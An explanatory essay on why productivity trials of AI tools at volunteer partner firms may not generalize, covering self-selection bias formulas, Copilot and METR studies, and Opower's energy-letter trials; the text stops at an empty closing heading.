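# Why productivity studies of AI from volunteer firms may not generalize

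## What a study of volunteer firms measures

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company and found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks software developers completed by 26%. That figure describes the 4,867 developers in those trials. A bank deciding whether to buy the same assistant, or an economist estimating AI's effect on national output, wants to know the effect on people at firms that did not take part.

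Much of the best-known evidence on AI at work comes from companies like these, which let researchers analyse what happened when some of their staff got a new tool. Such a company is a *partner firm*. The firms or workers that someone wants to draw conclusions about are the *target population*. Partner firms are volunteers, and their workers often are too, so the people in a study can differ from the target population, most importantly in how much the tool helps them.

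### What the lottery settles

In a randomized field experiment, researchers use a lottery to decide which workers get the tool while doing their ordinary jobs. Each worker has two possible results for the month, one with the tool and one without, but researchers can observe only one of them. Because the lottery makes the two groups alike on average in skill, workload and enthusiasm, any gap between their results beyond what chance would produce comes from the tool. That gap estimates the *average treatment effect*, the mean difference that having the tool makes across a stated group.

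An estimate has *internal validity* if it is right for the people actually studied, which a lottery ensures apart from chance error. The 26% estimate has a standard error of 10.3 points, so the plausible range is roughly 6% to 46%. An estimate has *external validity* if it holds for people, firms, places or times outside the study. If one insurer runs a perfect lottery and finds a 10% gain, a neighbouring insurer learns the effect on that firm's staff, but not necessarily on its own, because none of its own staff were in the lottery.

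*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) credits field experiments with greater external validity than laboratory ones because they capture behaviour in actual workplaces. That comparison is fair, but a real workplace can still be unusual, and the coding trials hint that results depend on the workplace. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* notes that results varied across the three experiments. An account from the business school MIT Sloan adds that less-experienced developers took up the assistant more and gained more from it, so a firm of experienced developers should expect a different average effect from the same software.

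The economist John List thinks his profession treats selection into studies far too lightly. In *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term* (2026), he observes that an editor would reject a paper in which workers chose whether to get the treatment, but accepts papers in which people chose whether to enter the study, as long as the conclusion mentions it as a limitation. He shows that the two biases are algebraically the same term. Both arise from *selection on gains*, meaning that participation is correlated with how much one benefits. When this selection happens among firms or other study sites, the resulting gap between the effect at the studied sites and the effect in the target population is called *site selection bias*.

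### Where selection gets in

A worker's data reaches a researcher only after a string of decisions by other people, and any of them can tilt the sample.

The sample in a study of volunteer firms depends first on which firms are invited. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the 66 firms in a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting sample as large firms interested in adopting the tool early.

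The organisation then has to agree. The UK government's Copilot experiment in late 2024, which covered 20,000 employees, required each participating body to commit to at least 1,000 licences, which a small agency could hardly do. The *participation rate*, the share of those invited who take part, summarises this step. It is most informative when researchers count the organisations that declined as carefully as those that agreed.

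Within an organisation, workers volunteer or someone nominates them. Participants in the Australian government's Copilot trial nominated themselves. The Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges in *Methodological limitations* that this introduced some selection bias and that the participants' mix of job types and grades differed from that of the public service as a whole.

Even a fixed set of workers can choose which tasks to submit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid open-source developers to list their upcoming tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI (METR 2026). Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. AI helps most on tasks like these, so leaving them out probably made the measured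 speedup too small.

Requiring consent to use people's data also narrows a study's sample. The UK's Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. It then asked licence holders to keep a diary, and only 32% returned one with consent to analyse it. The balance of volunteers and randomly chosen staff among those who replied differed from what the department expected by far more than chance would explain. The department left its results unweighted because it found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups. This is limited reassurance, because the tests it lists for the two groups cover satisfaction, training hours and the number of tasks recorded, but not the time people saved.

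Workers with a licence also decide whether to use the program. In the 66-firm trial, the average share of weeks in which workers used Copilot ranged from 6.3% at one firm to 75% at another.

Firms can also influence which results are published. In his textbook on social research, *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik warns that most companies will refuse an experiment that could hurt their business or reputation, and that partners may press researchers to reframe an unwelcome finding or try to block it. In medicine, Matthias Briel and colleagues examined 647 trial protocols and found that 70% mentioned an agreement on publication rights between industry and the academic investigators, according to Medical Xpress (2016). In 86% of those agreements, the company could disapprove or at least review the results. The evidence for AI is thinner and consists largely of press reports. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused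 of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, for example, relays a WIRED story that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economists.

When firms or tasks drop out of a study before randomization, the result describes a different group, but the comparison within that group stays sound. Two firms agreed to join the Copilot trial and then never randomized, leaving 66, and METR's developers withheld some tasks before randomization. However, some of METR's developers also failed to finish tasks after those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Losses like these make the two groups of tasks differ, which also damages internal validity.

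### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

A trial can measure both the effect of offering a tool and the effect on those who use it, and the two differ because many people ignore a tool they are given. Suppose a trial randomly gives an AI assistant to 100 of 200 workers. Forty use it and save 5 hours a week each, while the other sixty never use it and save nothing. The average saving across all 100 is 2 hours a week. This is the *intent-to-treat effect*, the effect of offering the tool, whether or not people use it.

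Dividing the 2-hour gap between the groups by the share of people whom the offer turned into users gives the *complier effect*, also called the local average treatment effect, which is 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 hours. The same method works if some workers who lost the lottery use the assistant anyway. If 10% of them do and also save 5 hours each, their group saves 0.5 hours on average, and the gap between the groups shrinks to 1.5 hours. The offer then raises use by 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%, and 1.5 ÷ 0.30 is again 5. This calculation assumes that the offer has no effect on people who don't use the assistant and that it doesn't discourage anyone from using it.

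The two answers can differ widely. Dillon and colleagues report that Copilot cut email by 1.3 hours a week per worker offered it and by 3.6 hours per regular user. Someone budgeting for a company-wide purchase needs the average per worker offered the tool, but the published figure will be wrong for their company if usage there differs from usage at the partner firms. In the invented example, increasing the number of users from 40 to 80 out of 100 workers would double the average saving to 4 hours only if the new users gained as much as the original 40. There is no particular reason to think they would, since the trial has no data on them using the assistant.

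List rejects defending a volunteer sample in the same way, as simply "the effect for those who took part". A known lottery defines the compliers, even though nobody can identify them individually, whereas volunteers sorted themselves by a process that nobody designed and usually nobody measured. He grants that the volunteers' average effect is a valid result about real people, but objects that authors and readers then apply it to a different population without saying so.

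### Three target populations

A study therefore needs to state which firms its estimate is meant to describe. For AI at work, there are at least three possible groups. The first is all firms, including those that will never buy the tool unprompted, and a finance ministry needs an estimate for this group to forecast national productivity. The second is firms that will adopt by choice, which is the relevant group for a vendor or a manager already inclined to buy. The third is firms that will adopt under pressure from a big client, a parent company or competitors.

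Suppose that, of 100 equal-sized firms, 30 would buy an AI assistant voluntarily and raise their output by 12%, while the other 70 would adopt it only if pushed and would gain 2%. A research team recruits a few of the 30 willing firms, runs flawless randomized trials and reports a 12% gain. That estimate is correct for firms that adopt by choice, but it is more than twice the 5% average across all 100 firms and six times the gain for the reluctant ones. Collecting more data from the same partner firms would not reveal the problem.

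List writes β for the gain to a given firm or worker, P = 1 for entering the study, and P* = 1 for taking part in the market or policy that the conclusion is about. The study estimates E(β | P = 1), the average gain among those who entered. The useful quantity is E(β | P* = 1), the average gain among those who take part in the market or policy. If the same process governs both kinds of entry, the two averages are equal and volunteers are the right people to study. For this to hold, List requires that the eventual programme also be opt-in, with similar information and similar costs of joining. A trial in which the vendor runs training sessions may not meet these conditions, even when using the later product is voluntary.

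Firms that are reluctant to adopt AI don't necessarily have the least to gain from it. A hospital may hold off because its lawyers are worried about patient records, then benefit greatly once head office requires it to adopt. Whether a trial of willing firms overstates or understates the benefit to other firms depends on why those firms hold back, which the trial doesn't measure.

NHS England is giving Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff after a trial with 30,000 people reported that it saved 43 minutes a day, according to Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. The saving will carry over if the larger group uses Copilot as much as the trial group did and gains as much when using it, but the size of the trial doesn't guarantee either.

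### Changing tools and universal access

If researchers drew firms at random from the whole economy and every firm agreed to take part, selection would no longer be a problem, but two other obstacles to generalizing the result would remain.

AI tools change, so a study's results may not hold for later versions. In METR's first study, with data from February to June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In the experiment METR began that August, ten of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. Better software presumably explains part of the difference. But developers had also become choosier about joining and about which tasks they submitted, and METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, so selection changed along with the tools. METR considers the data only very weak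 evidence of how much the speedup has grown. The Copilot trial, which ran from September 2023 to October 2024, also measured an early version of its product.

The other obstacle is that a tool's effects may change once everyone has it. The median worker in the Copilot trial had one close colleague with a licence. Workers spent less time on email, which a person can manage alone, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues suggest that changing meetings takes agreement among coworkers. Wider access might therefore bring gains that the trial could not detect, but it might also remove others. A consultancy that drafts bids faster than its rivals wins work from them, and it loses that advantage when the rivals buy the same assistant. A lottery among workers at one firm, or among a few dozen firms, compares people who have the tool with people who don't, while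 most people still lack it.

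## How self-selection changes an estimate

Suppose a research team invites 100 equal-sized firms to test an AI assistant, which would raise output by 20% at 20 of them and by 5% at the other 80. The average treatment effect across all 100 is 8%. Half of the high-gain firms and a tenth of the low-gain firms volunteer, so the study includes ten firms that gain 20% and eight that gain 5%. The volunteers' average gain is (10 × 20 + 8 × 5) ÷ 18 = 13.3%. Even if the team randomizes access to the assistant perfectly within each of the 18 firms, its estimate is 5.3 percentage points too high for the 100 it invited.

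### The covariance identity

List expresses this gap in one line. With P and β defined as before, and P = 0 for a firm that stays out,

E(β | P = 1) − E(β) = Cov(P, β) / E(P)

The left side is the volunteers' average gain minus everyone's average gain. E(P) is the participation rate, which is 0.18 in the example. The covariance Cov(P, β) is positive when firms with larger gains are more likely to take part, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when gains and participation are unrelated.

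The identity follows from the definition of covariance, Cov(P, β) = E(Pβ) − E(P)E(β). Since P is 1 for firms that join and 0 for firms that don't, E(Pβ) is the participation rate times the participants' average gain, or E(P)E(β | P = 1). Substituting this into the definition and dividing by E(P) gives Cov(P, β)/E(P) = E(β | P = 1) − E(β), whatever the firms' reasons for joining.

In the example, E(Pβ) is 240 ÷ 100 = 2.4 and E(P)E(β) is 0.18 × 8 = 1.44, so the covariance is 0.96. Dividing by 0.18 gives 5.3, the gap found above.

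Selection can also lower the estimate. If a tenth of the high-gain firms and half of the low-gain firms volunteer, the trial has 42 firms with an average gain of 5.7%, which is 2.3 percentage points too low. The covariance is −0.96, the same size as before but negative, and the gap is smaller because more firms took part.

Volunteer firms may be bigger, richer or more productive than other firms without biasing the estimate. If the tool raises productivity by the same percentage at every firm, the covariance is zero and the estimate from volunteers is correct for the rest. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports a trial outside AI that measured the effect of a structured repayment contract both on borrowers who chose it and on borrowers who did not. The choosers seemed more likely to default to begin with, but the trial found no evidence that they benefited more from the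 contract, and the non-choosers may have saved as much money or more.

### A model of signing up

To gauge how large the covariance might be, List uses a Roy model, named after the economist A. D. Roy, in which people pick the option they expect to suit them best. A person or firm signs up for a study when

γE(β | I) + Z′δ − v ≥ 0

I is what the firm knows when invited, so E(β | I) is the gain it expects, and γ is the weight it puts on that expected gain. Z covers other things that make joining easier or harder, such as payment, the time required, or trust in the researchers, and δ holds their weights. The last term, v, is whatever remains particular to that firm. The left side is the firm's propensity to join, and ρ is the correlation between that propensity and the firm's actual gain.

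ρ can differ from zero even if managers forecast their gains badly or not at all. If firms join because they have idle IT staff, and idle IT staff also make an AI assistant work better, then ρ is positive. Forecasts add to this when the invitation helps people judge whether they will benefit. Economics laboratories often recruit students with a flyer that promises $20 for an hour of decision-making, which gives no clue about who will benefit. A company that agrees to test an AI assistant knows what it is testing, and its managers probably have a view on whether it will help.

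The model leads to a formula for the bias:

bias = ρ × σ × λ(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of gains across firms, and p is the participation rate. λ(p) is how far the average joiner's propensity to join lies above the average for all invited firms, in standard deviations. It equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and φ is the height of the curve there. λ is 0.80 when half of the invited firms join and 1.75 when only one in ten does, because the joiners then come from further out in the tail.

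The formula assumes that gains and the propensity to join are jointly normal (a two-dimensional bell curve), so a firm's expected gain rises by ρσ for each standard deviation increase in its propensity to join. Joiners' propensity is on average λ(p) standard deviations above the mean, so the bias is ρσλ(p).

In the formula, List sets ρ to 0.3, which he regards as modest sorting, and σ equal to the average effect. The table shows the results for a tool whose true average effect is 10%, first with his values and then with ρ changed to −0.3.

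| Participation rate | λ(p) | Measured effect, ρ = 0.3 | Measured effect, ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 12.4% | 7.6% |
| 25% | 1.27 | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 2.06 | 16.2% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 2.42 | 17.3% | 2.7% |

At a participation rate of 10%, the same tool could appear to raise output by 15.3% or by 4.7%, depending only on whether the firms that gain more are more or less willing to take part. This range widens as participation falls, so the average is less reliable when a study has trouble recruiting firms.

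These figures illustrate what could happen, because the value 0.3 is an assumption and a bell curve may describe the gains from AI poorly. In the 100-firm example, σ is 6 points and λ(0.18) is about 1.46, so ρ = 0.3 would produce a bias of only 2.6 points. The actual bias is 5.3 points, which requires much stronger sorting, with ρ at about 0.61. If all 18 volunteers were high-gain firms, the bias would be 12 points, but the formula cannot give more than 8.7 even when ρ is 1. When a minority of firms gets most of the benefit, the formula can understate the bias in a volunteer sample.

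### Why partner firms may gain more than others

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, points out that randomized trials often need highly capable partners, whose programmes may work better than the average organisation's. He adds that organisations that already know their programme works are more willing to let outsiders measure it. A company with well-organised data and a good training department is an easier partner for an AI trial, and the same qualities probably help its staff get more out of the tool.

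In the Copilot trial, Dillon and colleagues found that a worker's firm alone explained 25.6% of the variation in how often workers used the assistant, while workers' earlier habits in email, meetings and documents explained 11.8%. Industry explained less than a fifth as much as the firm did. The researchers suspect that training or management practices explain the differences between firms, but they could not observe either. All of these firms were large and wanted to adopt early, so usage could well vary more among firms in general.

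People have to learn how to use AI, so a trial at a firm whose staff already know the tools will overstate what a firm of beginners can expect in its first months. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running trials of language models. One of them, from an AI company, expected little benefit for a complete novice but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning. Most of the studies these practitioners worked on recruited through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach, which would favour people already interested in AI.

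Keen staff may also bias an estimate upward, but people who are keen to use AI do not necessarily gain more from it. The survey *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that intrinsic motivation to work strongly predicted whether someone used generative AI. It also found that men were 6.7 percentage points more likely than women to use it, but that male and female users did not detectably differ in the share of time they saved. A trait can therefore make people more likely to enter a sample without changing the average gain.

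The people who use a tool most are sometimes the weaker workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, in which customer-service agents could use or ignore an AI assistant's suggestions. Nearly 18% of the agents given access never used it. Agents with shorter tenure, lower customer ratings and longer chats tended to use it more. If weaker agents also gain the most, as less-experienced developers did in the coding trials, a sample of enthusiastic users would overstate the average gain even though it contains few top performers.

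Managers can also place a pilot where they expect it to succeed. A bank might try an assistant on the team that writes standard letters and leave out the branch staff, who spend most of their time talking to customers. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that firms in the Copilot trial may have recruited workers suited to being enthusiastic early adopters. Such placement makes commercial sense when licences are scarce, but the resulting average is weak evidence of how the assistant would affect the branch staff.

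### Why partner firms may gain less

Good management can also reduce what a new tool adds. Allcott notes that innovative organisations, which are the most willing to test something, may already have many effective programmes in the same area. If returns diminish, a new programme helps them less than it would help an average organisation. A law firm with excellent templates and document search may save little time with an AI drafting tool, while a disorganised competitor that would never agree to a trial could save a great deal. Whether good management raises or lowers the gain depends on whether the tool complements the firm's other systems or replaces them, which can vary between tasks in the same company.

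A related problem is that the comparison group may already be using AI. The economist James Heckman (2020) calls the general problem *substitution bias* in *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*. If people in the control group can get something similar elsewhere, the trial compares the tool with their best alternative instead of with nothing. Paskov and colleagues quote a practitioner who contrasts this with drug trials, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. Some workers in the Copilot trial's control group obtained Copilot licences, and others may have used ChatGPT.

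*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its control group used AI, despite being told not to consult outside sources. During the task, 31% of the group left the web page. The 13% estimate is based on direct evidence and sudden jumps in the length of people's answers. The gap in AI use between the two groups was about 70 percentage points, but would have been a little over 80 if nobody in the control group had used AI. If those who did gained as much from it as everyone else, the measured effect of offering the assistant was about a sixth smaller than it would have been against a control group without AI.

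Self-selection can skew an estimate when staff at partner firms already use more or less AI than staff elsewhere. Technology companies and early adopters agree to trials more readily, and workers in their control groups are probably also the most likely to use a chatbot during the trial. A trial at such a company may correctly measure the effect of an extra licence there but understate the effect of a first AI tool at a firm that has none.

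### When the lottery puts people off

A randomised trial changes the usual offer by adding a chance of getting nothing. Heckman, updating an argument he first published in 1992, argues that this can change who takes part, and he calls the resulting distortion *randomization bias*. People who dislike risk may not apply, and people who need to plan around a training place may look elsewhere. Organisations that must turn away some suitable applicants have to recruit more applicants, and may accept people they would normally reject.

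Heckman also describes when a lottery does not bias an estimate of the average effect on participants. The estimate is right if the lottery leaves participation unchanged. If participation does change, the estimate is still right as long as everyone gains the same amount, or gains differ but the differences don't affect people's decisions to join. Bias can arise when gains vary and people decide whether to join based on what they expect to gain, which is also when ρ differs from zero.

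His main evidence comes from the 1980s, when a research organisation tried to recruit local job-training centres for a randomized evaluation of a US government programme. More than 90% refused. Of 228 centres, 62% cited the ethics or public relations of random assignment, and 48% feared they would miss their recruitment targets. The organisers raised the compensation sevenfold and, for some centres, agreed to turn away as few as a sixth of applicants instead of half. Medicine has the same difficulty. In a study of treatments for a childhood disease, 4% of parents refused the part without random assignment, but 34% of a subsample of those parents refused a randomized part, although the treatments were equally unthreatening.

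Refusals show that the lottery changes the sample, but not how much it changes the measured effect. Heckman describes a trial of a cirrhosis treatment in which patients who lost the lottery died at a substantially lower rate than patients who had refused to take part, although both groups received the same alternative care. The groups differed in health without the treatment, but that difference alone doesn't show which group would have gained more from it.

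*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the Copilot trial, found that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the study because participants had only a 50% chance of getting a licence. Each firm could buy up to 300 licences and had to allocate at least 50 by lottery, so it could give many of the rest directly to those workers. If firms prioritized the workers who stood to gain most, the trial understated Copilot's value. If they prioritized senior people regardless of those people's use for the tool, the estimate could be too high or too low. Firms may also have filled the lottery pool with enthusiasts, which would raise the estimate.

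The direction of the bias is clearer for METR's developers. Some held back tasks, and a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concludes that it was missing the developers most optimistic about AI, and that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup. If those optimists are right about how much AI speeds them up, ρ is negative, but METR's earlier work found such self-assessments quite unreliable. METR also thinks the bias is limited, because the refusals and withheld tasks seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks.

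### A risky trial needs a willing firm

In most of the mechanisms above, firms join for a reason that happens to be linked to their gains. *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings* (Ahlin, 2023) covers firms that join because of their expected gains. In its model, a researcher has to find a willing site, such as a firm or a bank, for a treatment that could make things worse there. The site's manager has a partly accurate forecast of the effect. The net benefit of agreeing to the trial is the expected short-run gain or loss for the people treated, plus the value of what the site learns, minus the cost of working with the researchers.

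Managers place little value on what a trial would teach them if they are impatient, doubt that it will be informative, or feel they already know the answer. They then agree to take part only if they expect the treatment to help, just as they would when deciding whether to adopt it without a trial. The same happens when the burden of taking part equals the value of learning. If the burden is greater, only managers who expect a clear gain will agree. This selection pushes the estimate up.

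If the treatment reaches only a tiny share of a site, taking part has no downside and managers value what they might learn, every site agrees and the self-selection bias disappears. A Copilot pilot with a few hundred licences in a multinational came closer to this case because it put little of the firm's output at risk. The firm still had to recruit at least twice as many workers as there were licences in the lottery and keep to the random assignment for six months. A trial that rebuilt an entire claims department around AI agents would be far riskier, and the firms willing to run it would probably be a more select group.

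Ahlin then compares the trial with a method that economists usually rank far below it, comparing firms that adopted with firms that didn't. Suppose an accounting system brings any firm to an efficiency score of 84. Without it, a quarter of firms score 70 and the rest score 90, so the first group gains 14 points, the others lose 6, and the average effect is a loss of 1. Only the inefficient firms want the system. A perfect trial at those firms would find a gain of 14. Comparing the adopters' 84 with the non-adopters' 90 gives a loss of 6, which is closer to the true average loss of 1. In this version of the model, the trial has the larger bias whenever fewer than half of the sites are willing to take part.

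The example's result depends on its assumptions. If firms start out equally efficient and differ only in how well the system works for them, the two methods are equally biased. If nearly every site would agree to a trial, the trial is better. Repeating the trial at additional volunteer firms does not help, because those firms are self-selected in the same way. When managers are too pessimistic about AI, only those with unusually good prospects agree to a trial, which makes volunteers less typical. Optimism has the opposite effect, so a wave of enthusiasm for AI could make volunteer firms more typical than they were when few managers had tried it.

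Ahlin does not measure how large the bias is in practice, and he assumes that managers want exactly what the researcher measures. Real managers may agree to an AI trial for publicity, a discount or a closer relationship with the vendor, and these motives could weaken the link between joining a trial and benefiting from it.

### When volunteers are the right sample

Someone who uses these studies to advise prospective buyers can reply that volunteers are the right people to study when later adoption is also voluntary and happens under similar conditions, as List grants. In the 100-firm example, if the same 18 firms that joined the trial later buy the assistant, their average gain will be 13.3%, and the 8% average for all firms is irrelevant to them.

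The reply fails when adoption spreads beyond the kind of firm that volunteered. If the price falls and all 20 high-gain firms buy the assistant along with 40 of the low-gain ones, the buyers' average gain is 10%, not the trial's 13.3%, even though every purchase is voluntary. Publishing the trial result may itself cause this by persuading managers who had correctly judged that the tool would do little for them.

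Self-selection can also make an estimate too low. If researchers provide free licences and a support team, some firms will join that would never pay for the product, so the trial may understate the gains of paying customers. Firms in the trial also enter a lottery with a 50% chance of going without the product, which ordinary buyers don't face. A trial of volunteers missed METR's reluctant developers, even though they use AI voluntarily.

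A national forecast depends on how many firms adopt AI as well as how much adopters gain. If 18 out of 100 equal-sized firms adopt and gain 13.3% each, total output rises by 2.4%. Applying 13.3% to the whole economy would overstate the increase more than fivefold. Applying the 8% average would also overstate it, because that assumes every firm adopts.

For a trial's estimate to apply to a rollout, firms and workers must have the same choices in both. Firms chose to enter the Copilot trial, and workers who received licences were free to ignore them. A company that chooses to buy Copilot but requires all its staff to use it matches the trial only in the firm's choice. Heckman argues that the useful figure for a compulsory programme is the effect on people assigned at random from everyone it covers, including those who would have turned it down.

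## Site selection in trials outside AI

In theory, volunteer firms could gain more or less from a tool than other firms do, so researchers have to measure the difference. This is hard because it requires an estimate of the effect at places that did not volunteer, where researchers can rarely run trials. The best measurements come from energy saving, schools and government, where researchers could study one programme at many sites or found another way to estimate the effect at sites outside the study.

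### Why one site is not enough

When individuals choose whether to enter a study, a few thousand of them are enough to examine the bias, because each person is a separate case. But if companies choose, a trial with 5,000 workers at one firm can measure the effect there precisely and still provide only one observation of how effects vary between firms. Allcott argues that measuring site selection bias therefore takes many sites, each with a sound trial of the same treatment, plus some way to infer the effect at sites without a trial. If the treatment differed between sites, a gap in results could come from the programmes rather than the sites.

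Applying one site's result to another requires assuming that the effect is the same at both, after adjusting for differences between their people. With many sites, a weaker assumption is enough, because effects can vary as long as the studied sites have the same average effect as the others. Choosing the sites at random ensures this, apart from chance differences, but adding more volunteer sites does not.

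The best-known attempt to evaluate a programme at many sites did not get the random sample of sites it was designed to use. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 set up training for disadvantaged Americans at about 600 local sites, and the government commissioned a randomized evaluation. According to the US Department of Labor's *Review of Recent Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003), the evaluators planned to select sites at random from 20 groups based on size, region and a measure of programme quality. They ended up approaching about 200 sites, and Allcott reports that 16 agreed. Heckman reports that more than 90% of centres refused.

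Nobody knows how the 8% acceptance rate affected the estimate. The 16 sites had about 270 people each, and earnings vary so much between people that an average over 270 of them is very noisy. When Heckman and Jeffrey Smith analysed the data, they could not reject the possibility that the training had the same effect at every site. If it did, the refusals would not have biased the estimate. But the data are also compatible with List's assumptions of modest sorting and a spread in effects as large as the average effect, under which an 8% participation rate would bias the estimate by more than half of its true value. Heckman called the study's evidence on external validity "indirect" and "hardly decisive".

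### Opower's home energy letters

Opower, an American company, happened to have a nearly ideal product for this purpose. Electricity utilities paid it to mail their customers a two-page letter, the Home Energy Report. A bar chart on the first page compared the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and the second page usually gave tips on using less. Leaving some addresses off a mailing list is easy, so almost every utility ran the programme as a randomized trial, with meter readings as the outcome. Households had to phone the utility to stop the letters, and only about 0.6% did so in the first year.

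By February 2013, 58 utilities had started 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households, or about one in twelve in the United States. In their first year the letters cut electricity use by 1.31% on average. The letter was almost the same everywhere, but the saving ranged from 0.50% at the weakest site to 2.63% at the strongest. The standard deviation across sites was 0.45 percentage points and the average standard error was 0.18, so chance explains only a small part of the spread.

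Allcott had detailed household records for only the first ten sites. He used them to forecast the savings at the 101 sites that started later, then compared the forecast with the actual savings. Few forecasters have better data, since the ten sites included 508,000 households and were spread around the country. The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at those ten sites but by an average of 1.26% at the later ones, so a forecast that simply assumed the early result would hold would have been too high by about a third.

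### Two adjustments that failed

To allow for differences between the early and later households, Allcott started with 12 household characteristics that might change how well the letter works, including income, education, house size and type of heating. He dropped the least significant one, re-estimated, and repeated this until every remaining characteristic had a statistically significant link to the size of the saving. The remaining characteristics make sense. Households whose first letter showed their use to be ten percentage points higher relative to their neighbours' saved about 0.27 percentage points more. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than homes that burned gas or oil, because turning down the thermostat lowers their electricity bill. Large houses and houses with pools also saved more.

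He then applied two standard methods. The regression method starts with the average effect at the early sites. For each household characteristic, it adds the difference between the later and early sites, multiplied by how much that characteristic changes the effect. Electric heating accounted for most of the adjustment, because 12% of homes at the early sites had it, compared with 36% at the later ones. For this characteristic, the method added 0.24 × 0.984, or about 0.24 points. The other method, reweighting, counts some early households more heavily until the early group's averages match those of the later sites.

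The regression forecast was about 1.9%, which was 0.66 percentage points too high, and the reweighted forecast was about 1.7%, which was 0.41 points too high. Neither error is plausibly due to chance. Errors of this size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million across the 882 large American utilities that might buy the programme.

The regression was worse than no adjustment because it adjusted in the wrong direction. It predicted that later households would save more than the early ones because more of them had electric heating, but they saved less. Allcott also found no correlation between the savings he predicted for individual sites and the savings they achieved. Electric heating did increase savings, and it was more common at the later sites, but some other difference outweighed it, and no household characteristic captured that difference.

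An earlier draft of the study shows how easily this can mislead a careful researcher. *Partner Selection into Policy Relevant Field Experiments* (Belot and James 2013) reports that Allcott and Sendhil Mullainathan had data from 14 Opower sites and compared Opower's partners with 939 American utilities on observable characteristics. They inferred that the letters would work less well at the partners than elsewhere, and suggested diminishing returns as the reason. Allcott later concluded the opposite using data from 111 sites.

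In the Opower data, randomized trials at other sites predicted a site's energy savings more accurately than a non-randomized estimate from the site itself. Allcott estimated the early sites' savings without using the random assignment, by comparing households' use before and after the letters began and, in a second version, adding untreated utilities in the same state as a control. Both estimates were far from the randomized result. These findings don't bear out the possibility, raised by Ahlin's model, that a perfect trial at volunteer sites can be further from the truth than a crude comparison of adopters with non-adopters.

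### Why the first sites did better

Part of the decline was deliberate. Many utilities began with their heaviest users of electricity, who have more to cut, and extended the mailing to other customers once it had worked. On average, each new group of customers at the same utility saved 0.09 points less than the group before. That drop shrinks towards zero after adjusting for how much electricity each group used, which suggests that starting with heavy users explains much of it. This was a sensible choice, because a programme that can reach only some customers in its first year should start with those who will save the most.

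The differences between utilities were much less planned. Opower's founders began with people they already knew, cold-called other utilities that might be interested, and talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign the first ten. According to the company's co-founder, neither side had much idea whether the letters would work on a large scale, let alone where they would work best. The early partners were still unusually good sites, but forecasts had little to do with it.

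One reason was that customers in richer and more environmentalist areas responded more strongly to a letter about saving energy. Utilities in those areas were also more likely to sign up, sometimes because their states required them to run conservation programmes.

Ownership also raised the early estimates. Investor-owned utilities earn money by selling electricity, so they have little reason to discourage its use. Most did not join until the early trials had succeeded and state mandates had tightened. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they trusted or read the company's mail less. By 2013 investor-owned utilities were over-represented among Opower's partners, so ownership was now lowering the estimates relative to the whole country.

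Utility size had the opposite effect from the start. Large utilities were more likely to join because they could spread the fixed costs over more customers, but their customers seem to have saved less energy. Allcott's explanation is that large utilities tend to serve cities, where people are less likely to know their neighbours and may care less how their energy use compares.

These utility characteristics predicted results better than the household characteristics had, but not well. Savings were about 0.175 percentage points smaller for each year later that a site started. Controlling for customers' income and attitudes, and for the utility's ownership, size and other conservation programmes, reduced that figure to 0.122, so site characteristics explained just under a third of the decline. Sixty-one of the 101 later sites had a combination of characteristics outside the range of the first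 ten, so the early data provided little evidence about places like them.

Allcott attributes much of the remaining decline to site characteristics he couldn't observe. But a nationwide change between 2009 and 2013, such as households switching to more efficient lighting, could have produced much the same decline by making the letters less effective everywhere in the later years. Start dates alone can't separate the two explanations. Some of the decline probably has nothing to do with selection, though the roles of heavy users, local attitudes and ownership are hard to explain without it.

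List's formula gives a rough estimate of how strong the selection was. The first ten sites are 9% of the 111, which makes λ about 1.8. After removing chance error, the standard deviation of the sites' true effects is about 0.41 points. The early sites beat the average of all 111 by about 0.4 points, so ρ is 0.4 ÷ (0.41 × 1.8), or a little over 0.5. That is well above the 0.3 that List treats as modest sorting, even though hardly anybody was trying to choose the sites with the largest effects.

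### More sites or random sites

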